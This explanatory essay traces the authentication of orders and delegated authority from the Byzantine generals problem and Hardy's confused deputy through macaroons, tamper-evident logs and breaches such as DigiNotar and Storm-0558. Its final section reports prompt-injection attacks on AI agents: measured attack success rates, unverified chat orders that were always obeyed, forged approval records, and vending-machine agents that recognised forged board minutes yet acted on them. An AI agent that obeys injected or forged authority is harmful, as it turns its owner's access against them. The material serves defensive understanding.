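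Even with signed orders, a treacherous commander can send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. But when the lieutenants exchange their orders, each holds two contradictory messages that only the commander could have signed, so both know he is the traitor. They then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. Three generals can therefore cope with one traitor, and with signatures a solution exists for any number of generals and traitors. Authentication codes made with a shared key would not work, because either lieutenant could have produced them.

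Honest people also sign conflicting orders. The treasurer may order a payment on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday. The sequence numbers that Lamport and colleagues recommend as a defense against replay also help recipients tell honest conflicts from dishonest ones. An order numbered 17 and a cancellation numbered 18 may reflect a change of mind, whereas two different orders numbered 17 suggest that the signer gave two recipients different versions.

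Agreement on an order doesn't make the order a good one. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods only ensure that every working processor uses the same value, which may be meaningless if it comes from a faulty sensor.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A lieutenant who reports an order adds nothing to it, but a deputy carries orders out, often with powers that the person asking doesn't have. This creates a problem even when everyone knows who asked. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

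Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file in which it would put debugging information. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, where it also kept a file called STAT with statistics on how customers used the programming language. So that the compiler could write to STAT, Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

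The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file where it should write debugging information. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to BILL and let it overwrite the billing records.

The request in this attack was genuine, unaltered and new, and a signature on it would have been valid. The error was to carry it out on the compiler's authority, when the customer had no authority over BILL. A city could make the same mistake with a payment agent that has access to every municipal account. If a clerk who may spend only the stationery budget enters the pension fund as the account to debit, and the bank checks only what the agent may do, the stationery will be charged to the pension fund.

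Hardy found a flaw in each repair he considered for the compiler. The compiler couldn't refuse all files outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also couldn't refuse all files in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. A rule against writing to BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to extend it for each new sensitive file.

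Tymshare's engineers then added a command that let a program choose whether to act on its own authority or the customer's. The compiler could then ask to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. By Hardy's last count, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

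### Capabilities and their critics

Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. A capability is like a room key, which only someone who has it can hand over, while a file name is like a room number, which anyone can give to a porter with a master key to get the room opened.

Under this scheme the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. The customer passes it another capability for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for BILL cannot pass one, even if they know the file's name. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle. He reports that the engineers expected capabilities to fill most of the storage, but that the system was usually smaller than comparable ones.

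Hardy held that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, and that designs which added them to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. To adopt the remedy, a company with a working system would have to replace much of it.

Critics also objected to capabilities in principle. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects three such objections: that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, which record who may use each object; that a capability system can't stop a holder from passing a capability on; and that an issuer can't take one back. In practice, a program needs a connection to the recipient to pass a capability on, and the system can withhold that connection. An issuer can keep the ability to take back access by handing out only a small intermediary program that forwards requests, and switching it off later.

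Gutmann (2015) objected to *Capability Myths Demolished* in a mailing-list reply with the same heading. He argued that one could "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice, and suggested "Monorail Myths Demolished" as a comparable title.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small programming language to test both sides' claims mathematically. They proved that access control and capabilities are not equivalent. Under access control, a program may hold a reference to an object it isn't allowed to change, and the system stops the program only when it tries to change the object, whereas their capability system stops the program from obtaining the reference at all.

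But they also proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities stop the compiler attack because the customer has to designate the output file explicitly. An attacker can still designate a resource implicitly, by giving the deputy information that affects which of its own capabilities it uses. For example, the compiler might hold capabilities for a numbered list of files and write to the file whose number the customer types. The customer passes no capability, and the compiler uses one it rightly holds. A payment agent that reads an invoice before choosing an account is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

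Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities stop all such attacks if programs are restricted in certain ways, but they considered these restrictions too severe for almost any practical use. They proposed tracking *provenance* instead, which means recording where each value came from. The system can then block an action on an object if anyone who influenced the action lacks authority over that object.

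### Speaking for the treasurer, or quoting her

Hardy complained that the compiler had no way to express which authority it intended to use. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a notation for such intentions and a working system that used it. They use the word *principal* for anything that can be the source of a statement, including people, machines, programs and encryption keys. A principal A *speaks for* a principal B, written A ⇒ B, if a statement by A entitles others to believe that B makes the same statement:

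(A ⇒ B) and (A says s) ⟹ B says s

Even an order straight from the treasurer depends on this relation, because a computer receives statements from a channel, such as a terminal or a key, and not directly from a person. To attribute a signed order to the treasurer, the bank must first accept that her key speaks for her.

New relations come from the *handoff* rule, under which B speaks for A if A says so. The treasurer can therefore let an agent speak for her by signing a statement that it does. The agent can't give itself this power, because the statement has to come from her or from someone who already speaks for her.

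*Quoting* is much weaker. "Agent | treasurer says s" means the agent says the treasurer says s. Lampson and colleagues add that the quoter could be mistaken or lying. Lieutenant 2 was quoting when he reported that the commander had told him to retreat.

Delegation falls between the two, and they represent it with a new compound principal, "agent *for* treasurer". The treasurer signs a statement that the agent speaks for this compound principal when quoting her, and the agent accepts by making the same statement. Both must consent because both contribute to whatever the compound principal says. The agent uses the delegated authority only when it explicitly quotes the treasurer, so it can't invoke that authority by accident when acting for itself.

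The same request to pay 40,000 euros can therefore reach the bank with four different meanings.

| What the bank has established | How it should treat the request |
|---|---|
| The agent made the request | As the agent's own |
| The agent quoted the treasurer, but there is no delegation | As the agent's claim about what the treasurer wants |
| The agent quoted the treasurer, and both signed a delegation | As a request from "agent for treasurer" |
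| The agent speaks for the treasurer | As the treasurer's own order |

Delegation lets the bank set a separate limit for the agent. The bank might accept orders for any amount from the treasurer but for no more than 50,000 euros from "agent for treasurer". If the agent simply speaks for her, the bank has no basis for applying the lower limit.

The notation also covers Hardy's compiler, which makes requests in its own name when it writes statistics and quotes the customer when it writes debugging information. If the access list for BILL includes the compiler but not the compiler quoting a customer, the operating system refuses requests to write debugging information there. This protects BILL only if the compiler's programmers remember to make it quote the customer.

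A delegation proves that the treasurer authorized the agent to act for her, but not that she asked for this payment. A dishonest or deceived agent can quote an order she never gave, and the bank will still find the delegation valid.

Lampson and colleagues made delegations expire after about 30 minutes, so the agent must then ask the treasurer for a new one. If the council dismisses the treasurer just after a renewal, the agent can keep using her authority for up to half an hour.

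Short-lived delegations are awkward for work that continues after a person logs out. Lampson and colleagues suggested an always-available service that would renew delegations on the person's behalf, but had not worked out the details. Their theory also doesn't cover timeliness, so the bank still needs nonces or timestamps to recognise an old request. In *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (1994), Wobber, Abadi and colleagues described an implementation with roles and delegations, and judged it efficient enough for a substantial community of users.

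### Permissions that each holder can narrow

In its basic form, "speaks for" delegates all of a party's authority. Lampson and colleagues mention a qualified form that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a file, and later designers expressed similar limits in certificates signed with public keys. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, observed that web services rarely used such certificates and relied instead on *bearer tokens*, secret values such as login cookies that give access to whoever presents them.

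A *macaroon* is a bearer token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. The restrictions are called *caveats*. To add one, a holder computes a new message authentication code, using the previous code as the key, and passes on only the new code.

Suppose the city's payment service has a secret key, K, and issues the treasurer a macaroon that permits any payment from the city's main account. The macaroon starts with a random identifier, n.

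1. The service computes t₀ = MAC(K, n) and gives the treasurer n and t₀.
2. The treasurer adds the caveat c₁, "at most 40,000 euros". Her software computes t₁ = MAC(t₀, c₁) and gives the payment agent n, c₁ and t₁.
3. The agent adds the caveat c₂, "only to the account on the supplier's invoice", with the account number written out. It computes t₂ = MAC(t₁, c₂) and gives n, c₁, c₂ and t₂ to a program that submits transfers.

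The transfer program sends its macaroon with a payment request. The service starts from K, computes t₀, t₁ and t₂ in turn, and compares t₂ with the code it received. If they match, it checks that the payment satisfies both caveats.

The transfer program can't remove the restriction on the account. A macaroon without c₂ needs the code t₁, which the program never received and can't work out from t₂. It would need t₀ to raise the limit in c₁ to 400,000 euros. It can add a caveat such as "at most 90,000 euros", but this has no effect because the service requires every caveat to hold and the limit of 40,000 still applies.

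The agent, however, has t₁ and can make another macaroon without c₂ at any time. A caveat restricts only the holders after the one who added it. If a fraudulent invoice deceives the agent, the agent will write the fraudster's account number into c₂, and the service will enforce that restriction.

The two caveats also don't limit the number of payments, so the transfer program could send 40,000 euros to the supplier twice and both requests would pass. To prevent this, the service would still need to keep a record of the payments it has made.

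Macaroons help with Hardy's problem because they work much like capabilities. If the transfer program has no general right to move money and must present the macaroon that came with each request, a clerk without a macaroon for the pension fund can't use the program to move the fund's money.

### Asking a third party

Like any bearer token, a macaroon works for anyone who steals a copy. A holder can reduce the risk by adding caveats that limit its use to a few minutes or to one network address. Birgisson and colleagues regard as their main innovation the *third-party caveat*, which makes the permission depend on fresh evidence from a different service.

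The treasurer could use a caveat to require confirmation from the council's staff register that she is still in office. Her software chooses a new key, r, and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The register can decrypt one copy, along with the condition it has to check, and the payment service can decrypt the other. Before paying, the transfer program sends the register its part of the caveat. If the treasurer still holds office, the register issues a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, based on r. The payment service decrypts its own copy of r and uses it to check the discharge.

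This deals with standing, which neither a signature nor a nonce can establish. A discharge can expire within seconds, so it may be much more recent evidence than the treasurer's original permission. The payment service needs no direct relationship with the register, but the treasurer must trust the register's answers.

If a phishing site tricks the transfer program into sending its request there, the site's operator could replay the discharge with another macaroon that contains the same caveat. To prevent this, the program hashes the codes of the discharge and the main macaroon together before sending them, so that the discharge works only with that macaroon.

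Birgisson and colleagues claim only that macaroons are more efficient and easier to adopt than the older public-key systems. But adoption has had difficulties: Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons, lists the lack of a standard among the reasons to avoid them and describes the most common software library as quirky and not widely liked.

Checking a macaroon requires the shared key K, and anybody who has K can create a macaroon with any caveats, so only the payment service can safely check macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version without this limitation. Like other shared-key codes, a macaroon can't settle a later dispute between the treasurer and the service.

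## Audit records that show tampering, 1991 to 2024

If the treasurer and the payment service later dispute an order, they need a record that neither could have rewritten. Clerks in medieval chanceries kept a simple version of this record by copying outgoing letters into registers. Anyone who doubted a letter could ask the office to compare it with the copy. The comparison would expose a few words changed by light erasure, even if the seal was genuine.

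Papal clerks registered only some of the letters they sent, so a letter missing from the register could still be genuine. If a letter differed from its register entry, the difference alone did not show which text was wrong. For example, a reader who has only the two versions of Innocent III's list of forgery methods can't tell whether somebody added two items or left two out. The register also gave no protection against tampering by the people who kept it.

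### From a stored copy to linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991) took up this problem for computer files in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. An inventor can date an idea by writing it in a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, because removing or inserting a page leaves traces, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any.

They started with a service that works much like a register. A client sends it a document, the service stores a copy with the date, and in a dispute somebody compares the document with the stored copy. They saw four drawbacks: the service can read everything, long documents cost a lot to send and store, the service may damage or lose its copy, and it may conspire with a client to give a document a false date.

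Hashes and signatures deal with the first three problems. The client sends only a digest of the document. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate, so it doesn't need to store anything. But a dishonest service can still sign a false date.

Haber and Stornetta's main solution makes each certificate depend on the ones before it. For the nth request, the certificate is

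Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the digest of the document. The last part, Lₙ, links the certificate to the previous one:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Lₙ includes a hash of the previous link, so it depends indirectly on every earlier request. A record in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it is called a *hash chain*. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who made that request.

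Suppose that on Friday the city bribes the service to backdate a payment order's certificate to Monday noon. The service issued certificates 501 and 502 around that time, and a law firm holds 502, which contains the digest from 501. If the service now issues the city a second certificate numbered 501, a challenger can ask the law firm for 502 and see that the digests don't match. The service also can't prepare a certificate for next Monday, because it doesn't yet have the digests that will immediately precede that certificate.

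The service could name an accomplice as the next client, but the challenger can then ask for the certificate after that one, and keep following the chain in either direction. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only way to cheat was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Because the scheme depends on clients keeping their certificates, a second version links each certificate to several neighbours, so that a challenger needs to find only one of them.

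They also proposed a scheme that needs no central service. The document's digest determines, through a pseudorandom calculation, which k clients must sign it with the current time. A forger has to keep changing the document until the calculation selects only accomplices. If half of all clients are dishonest and k is 50, this takes about 2⁵⁰ attempts on average, or roughly a million billion.

Publishing the digests makes a false chain much harder to pass off. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) describes how the company Surety has used the linking idea since 1995, and includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current digest in the *New York Times*. A false chain would have to match the digest in every printed copy of the newspaper. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*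 that the scheme's security depends on certain hash values being reliably available.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time. It doesn't show that the document was new, since anyone can submit a ten-year-old file today, or who had the authority to write it. A clerk could forge the treasurer's order and still get a reliable timestamp for it.

### Logs on a machine that an intruder may take over

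In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that keeps its own log and only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that a bank inspects from time to time. If somebody breaks into the wallet, the bank wants to be able to rely on the entries made before the break-in.

The wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key, A₀. In outline, the wallet does three things for each entry j:

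1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted entry j).
2. It computes an authentication code with the current key, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), and stores it in the log.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 200 and finds key A₂₀₁. He needs A₁₅₀ to change entry 150, but nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover it. Entries 190 to 200 might reveal how he got in, and he can delete them, but he can't fill the gap because a new entry 190 would need a key that the wallet has erased. The bank knows A₀, so it can compute every key, check every code and notice the gap. If the intruder cuts the log off at entry 189, the log will lack the closing entry that the bank expects.

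From entry 201 on, the intruder has the current key and the wallet will log whatever he wants. Schneier and Kelsey add that a devious enough intruder could hide the real break-in and log a phony one hours later, so the log can't establish that the machine was sound up to a given time. The same limit applies to an AI agent that writes its own log. They also point out that no cryptographic method can stop an intruder from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium the machine can write to but not erase, such as a paper printout.

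Machines can also protect one another's logs. In another of Schneier and Kelsey's protocols, when two wallets connect, they exchange their latest chain values and each logs the other's. If the owner of one wallet later rewrites its log, the other wallet's log still contains the old value.

Because the codes rely on a shared key, the bank could forge the log it is supposed to check. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) is a reply to a 2006 message in which Kelsey wrote that Jason Holt had since extended the method to digital signatures. Kelsey added that at least two other people seemed to have had the original idea independently.

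### DigiNotar's missing certificate

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued *certificates*, signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers use them to tell a real site from an impostor. Because browsers around the world accepted DigiNotar's signature, it could vouch for any site, including Google's.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach. On 1 July he reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July he produced his first false certificate. A routine daily check on 19 July found 128 false certificates, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). DigiNotar found another 129 the next day. It revoked them, declaring them invalid, and by the end of the month it thought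 it had contained the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for Google's sites. In August attackers used it to intercept the traffic of Google users at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They probably redirected people to false versions of the sites, where they could collect passwords. The attack ended after a user in Iran saw a Chrome warning about the certificate and wrote about it on a Google forum. By then nearly seven weeks had passed since the intruder produced the certificate.

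DigiNotar's records did not contain this certificate's serial number. Many browsers had sent the number to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate had been revoked, as browsers routinely do. Under the standard that DigiNotar followed, the normal answer for a number with no record was "good", so the company was in effect confirming every forged certificate that it had not already listed as revoked. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the answer for unknown numbers to "revoked".

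Investigators could not determine from DigiNotar's logs how many other false certificates existed. The company generally stored these on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found that somebody had tampered with the logs. Suspicious entries were therefore weak evidence, and the absence of such entries did not rule out false certificates. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but did not claim that the list was complete. It also thought the intruder might have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could then rely on any certificate from the affected servers, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

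After the breach, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, which records issued certificates in public logs outside the issuer's control. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes a later version of the design, which has experimental status. An issuer submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can refuse certificates without this timestamp, and website owners can monitor the logs for certificates they never requested.

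Browsers reject a certificate that is missing from the logs, so someone like the DigiNotar intruder would have to submit his false certificate to them, where Google could see it. Had this system existed in July 2011, Google could have found the certificate soon after he submitted it. Google would still have had to persuade DigiNotar to revoke the certificate, or browser makers to stop trusting DigiNotar. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate.

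### Three hashes for one record among eight

Someone also has to check that the log works as promised. A hash chain would make this slow. To confirm that record 6 belongs to a chain of a million records, a browser with only the latest digest would need data for every later record.

Certificate Transparency uses a *Merkle tree* instead, which hashes the records and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. For eight records it looks like this:

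```
                      root
                /              \
           H1-4                  H5-8
          /    \                /    \
      H1-2      H3-4        H5-6      H7-8
      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
    H1    H2  H3    H4    H5    H6  H7    H8
```

H6 is the hash of record 6, H5-6 is the hash of H5 and H6 together, and so on up to the *root*, which depends on all eight records. The calculation puts a 0 in front of each record and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so a forger can't pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records.

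Suppose a browser has record 6 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. The log sends three hashes, H5, H7-8 and H1-4, as an *inclusion proof*. The browser then calculates:

1. H6 from record 6
2. H5-6 from H5 and H6
3. H5-8 from H5-6 and H7-8
4. the root from H1-4 and H5-8

If the result matches the signed root, record 6 is in the log exactly as the browser has it. The operator could make an altered record pass only by finding two different inputs with the same hash. The browser doesn't need any of the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million records needs 20 hashes and one of about a billion needs 30, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

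An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log, so the operator could still remove or rewrite old records and sign a new root. A *consistency proof* rules this out by showing that the new version contains everything in the old one, in the same order.

Suppose the log had six records yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root combined H1-4 with H5-6. The log sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8, and anyone who kept yesterday's root can make two calculations:

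- yesterday's root = hash(H1-4, H5-6)
- today's root = hash(H1-4, hash(H5-6, H7-8))

Both results must match the roots that the operator signed. If the operator changed record 2 overnight, H1-4 changed too. The old value of H1-4 gives only yesterday's root and the new value gives only today's, so the operator can't produce a proof that matches both.

### Two versions of one log

These proofs don't guarantee that everyone sees the same log. An operator helping someone spy on a group of Google users could split the log into two versions after record 6. The operator would show those users' browsers a version with the false Google certificate as record 7, and show Google a version with a harmless certificate there. Each version is consistent with the first six records, so the browsers and Google could both check every proof and find nothing wrong.

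Cryptographers call this a *split view*. The operator can't easily end it, because no consistency proof can lead from the users' version to Google's. The operator must keep showing each group its own version and hope that the groups never compare roots. If they do, they will have two different signed roots for a log of the same size, which prove that the operator cheated, just as two contradictory signed orders prove that a commander is a traitor.

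A *witness* is an independent party that compares a log's roots. It keeps the latest root it has seen, requires a consistency proof for each new one and signs the new root only if the proof passes. Readers then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If a log has five witnesses and readers require four signatures, two rival roots would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An operator with two corrupt witnesses therefore can't get both roots accepted. But if two witnesses go offline, no new root can get enough signatures.

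Laurie and colleagues left such arrangements out of their specification. They acknowledged that a misbehaving log could evade the specification's checks by showing different versions of itself to different clients, and concluded that users must treat each log as a trusted third party for the time being. Surety's newspaper notice addresses the same problem, though more slowly, because every reader of the printed page sees the same value.

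### Payment orders missing from the sender's records

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders totaling about $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account. They used Bangladesh Bank's own connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. The New York Fed later stated that SWIFT's system had fully authenticated the orders. The authentication showed that the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's connection, but nobody with authority there had issued them.

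The New York bank carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million in total. Another bank on the route queried a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka in which the thieves had misspelt "foundation", and that money came back. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

The thieves also interfered with Bangladesh Bank's records. The security company BAE Systems analysed malware it believed the thieves had used. The malware changed two bytes of the SWIFT software in the computer's memory, which disabled a check on the message database. It could then delete records of chosen transfers and adjust the balances that staff saw. It also intercepted SWIFT's confirmation messages and sent doctored copies to the printer.

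Schneier and Kelsey had described a paper printout as a record that an intruder can't erase, but it preserves only what gets printed. When staff found the next day that the printer wasn't working, they assumed it was an ordinary fault. They fixed it on Saturday and found queries from New York about the payments, but the office there had already closed for the weekend.

A hash chain on Bangladesh Bank's server could have revealed deleted entries if the malware had let the software write them, but it would not have stopped the payments. The New York bank's records were better evidence because the thieves had no control over them. Comparing the two sets would have exposed the theft, since New York had received orders that Bangladesh Bank had no record of sending. The banks needed to compare their records before the money moved on, but their different weekends delayed the comparison.

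### Forged tokens in a customer's log

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's online mail service and in 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 messages from the US Department of State. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, describes how the group got in and how the department noticed.

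After someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed *token*, which the mail service accepts as proof of who the person is. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to make their own tokens with valid signatures. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the mail service accepted it for government mailboxes because Microsoft had published its consumer and enterprise keys through a common service without adequately updating the software that distinguished between them. Checking whether the key was valid for that type of account would have caused the service to reject these tokens, even though the key was genuine.

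The State Department paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that checked each access against the applications that normally opened those mailboxes. The department noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been mistaken for normal use, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

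Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. Ten days later it found that they were using tokens that its identity system had not issued, signed with the 2016 key. After Microsoft disabled the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every new use had to come from the intruders. This test resembles a chancery's search of its register for a suspect letter, except that Microsoft could identify a forgery from the key alone.

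Most of the other victims had no comparable log. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for them after the discovery, but it could not supply earlier records because it had not collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had entered its accounts on 21 June, but logs it provided later put the first access on 6 June. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims lacked the enhanced logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging to all customers at no extra charge.

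Microsoft also could not determine from its logs how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses and in September 2023 named a file left by a system crash as the most probable source, but it later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. It corrected its public statement in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft had happened.

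The forged tokens identified the hackers as valid users, so the State Department's log entries were false when they were written. Tamper protection such as a hash chain or Merkle tree would have preserved the false entries. The department's staff detected the intrusion because they had a separate record of which applications normally opened each mailbox, and because someone followed up on the alert.

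## How people and AI agents have been deceived by forged authority, 2022 to 2026

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a computer-generated imitation. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and learned only after contacting head office that nobody there had ordered them. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings.

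The employee rightly doubted the message, but tested it by joining a call that the same fraudsters had arranged. The video was prepared in advance, so asking an unexpected question, a spoken form of challenge–response, might have exposed it. This might not work against a fraudster who imitates a face and voice live. Phoning the chief financial officer at a number from the company's own directory would be a better check in both cases.

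Official figures don't yet isolate fraud that uses a generated voice or face. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), counted complaints in broader categories, including 32,424 about people posing as government officials and 24,768 about business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.

For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, with losses of more than $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists voice clones and believable videos among the methods. Most of the money, $632 million, was lost to investment fraud. Business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup case, accounted for about $30.3 million, according to the news site PPC Land. Arup's loss alone would be more than four-fifths of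 that. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI acknowledged its AI figures may be too low. Victims who don't realise that software generated the voice have no reason to mention AI in their complaints.

### Orders, quotations and records in one text

An AI agent usually has even less information than Arup's employee did for judging whether an instruction is genuine. The payment agent's context may contain the city's standing rules and a request from the treasurer, the only two items that can carry authority, along with an email in which a clerk quotes the treasurer, a supplier's invoice and a record of the previous day's payments.

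The surrounding software labels these pieces, but the model receives the labels and contents as a single sequence of *tokens*, the short units of text that it processes. Its developers train it to give some labels more weight than others, which makes it more likely to treat a quotation as a quotation but doesn't guarantee that it will. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agents of Chaos* that such systems can't reliably authenticate instructions, and that better engineering around the model will not completely remove this weakness.

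The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that a user's text could make the language model GPT-3 abandon the task a developer had given it. The programmer Simon Willison named the technique prompt injection, after an older attack on databases. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described an indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. An agent that follows them is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses its owner's authority for the attacker's purposes.

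In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured how often indirect attacks still work. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, files and messaging accounts. Their agent had live email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model.

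Orders from unverified members of a group chat worked every time on all five models. These made up only 15 of the 169 attacks, but the most resistant model fell for just 18 attacks in total (10.7%), so only three of the other 154 succeeded against it. The group-chat attacks needed no hidden text. Someone whose identity nobody had checked asked the agent in the chat to transfer money, for instance.

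This result may be partly due to the software around the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that such software may give outside messages a label that normally marks instructions. A model that obeys one of these messages is following the label, so the error lies in the software.

In another technique, the attacker forges a record instead of an order, inventing a series of earlier reviews so that everyone appears to have already approved a forbidden action. An agent that looks for evidence of approval will find it in the text the attacker wrote.

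### Minutes of a board that didn't exist

In November 2025 an AI agent called Claudius began running a vending machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had organised the trial with the start-up Andon Labs. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and bargained with the journalists in the office chat. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how the journalists set out to ruin the business.

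The first version used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newspaper's head of data journalism made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. It had also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and by then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a supervisor, another agent named Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. For a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, posted a forged document as proof that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added the minutes of an invented board meeting, which named people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval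 powers and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

Claudius reported the minutes to Seymour as an apparent fabrication and a fraud attempt. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should not obey the minutes until a board member had verified them. This check resembles the medieval rule that a judge with a doubtful letter should inquire at the office that supposedly issued it. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again, although the article mentions no confirmation.

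The agents identified the forgery and obeyed it anyway. Seymour's demand for confirmation was only another message in the conversation, and apparently nothing in the software kept the prices fixed until the confirmation arrived. The demand was also flawed if the agents relied on the minutes to decide who sat on the board, because Long would then have chosen the people who could confirm them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context had filled up with messages, which made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such failures, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers the public.

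Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), on the company's longer trial in its own offices, adds two possible reasons. The supervisor, Seymour, ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, Claudius, and so shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. In the office trial, Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Neither account describes an experiment to separate these explanations, such as giving the supervisor a different model.

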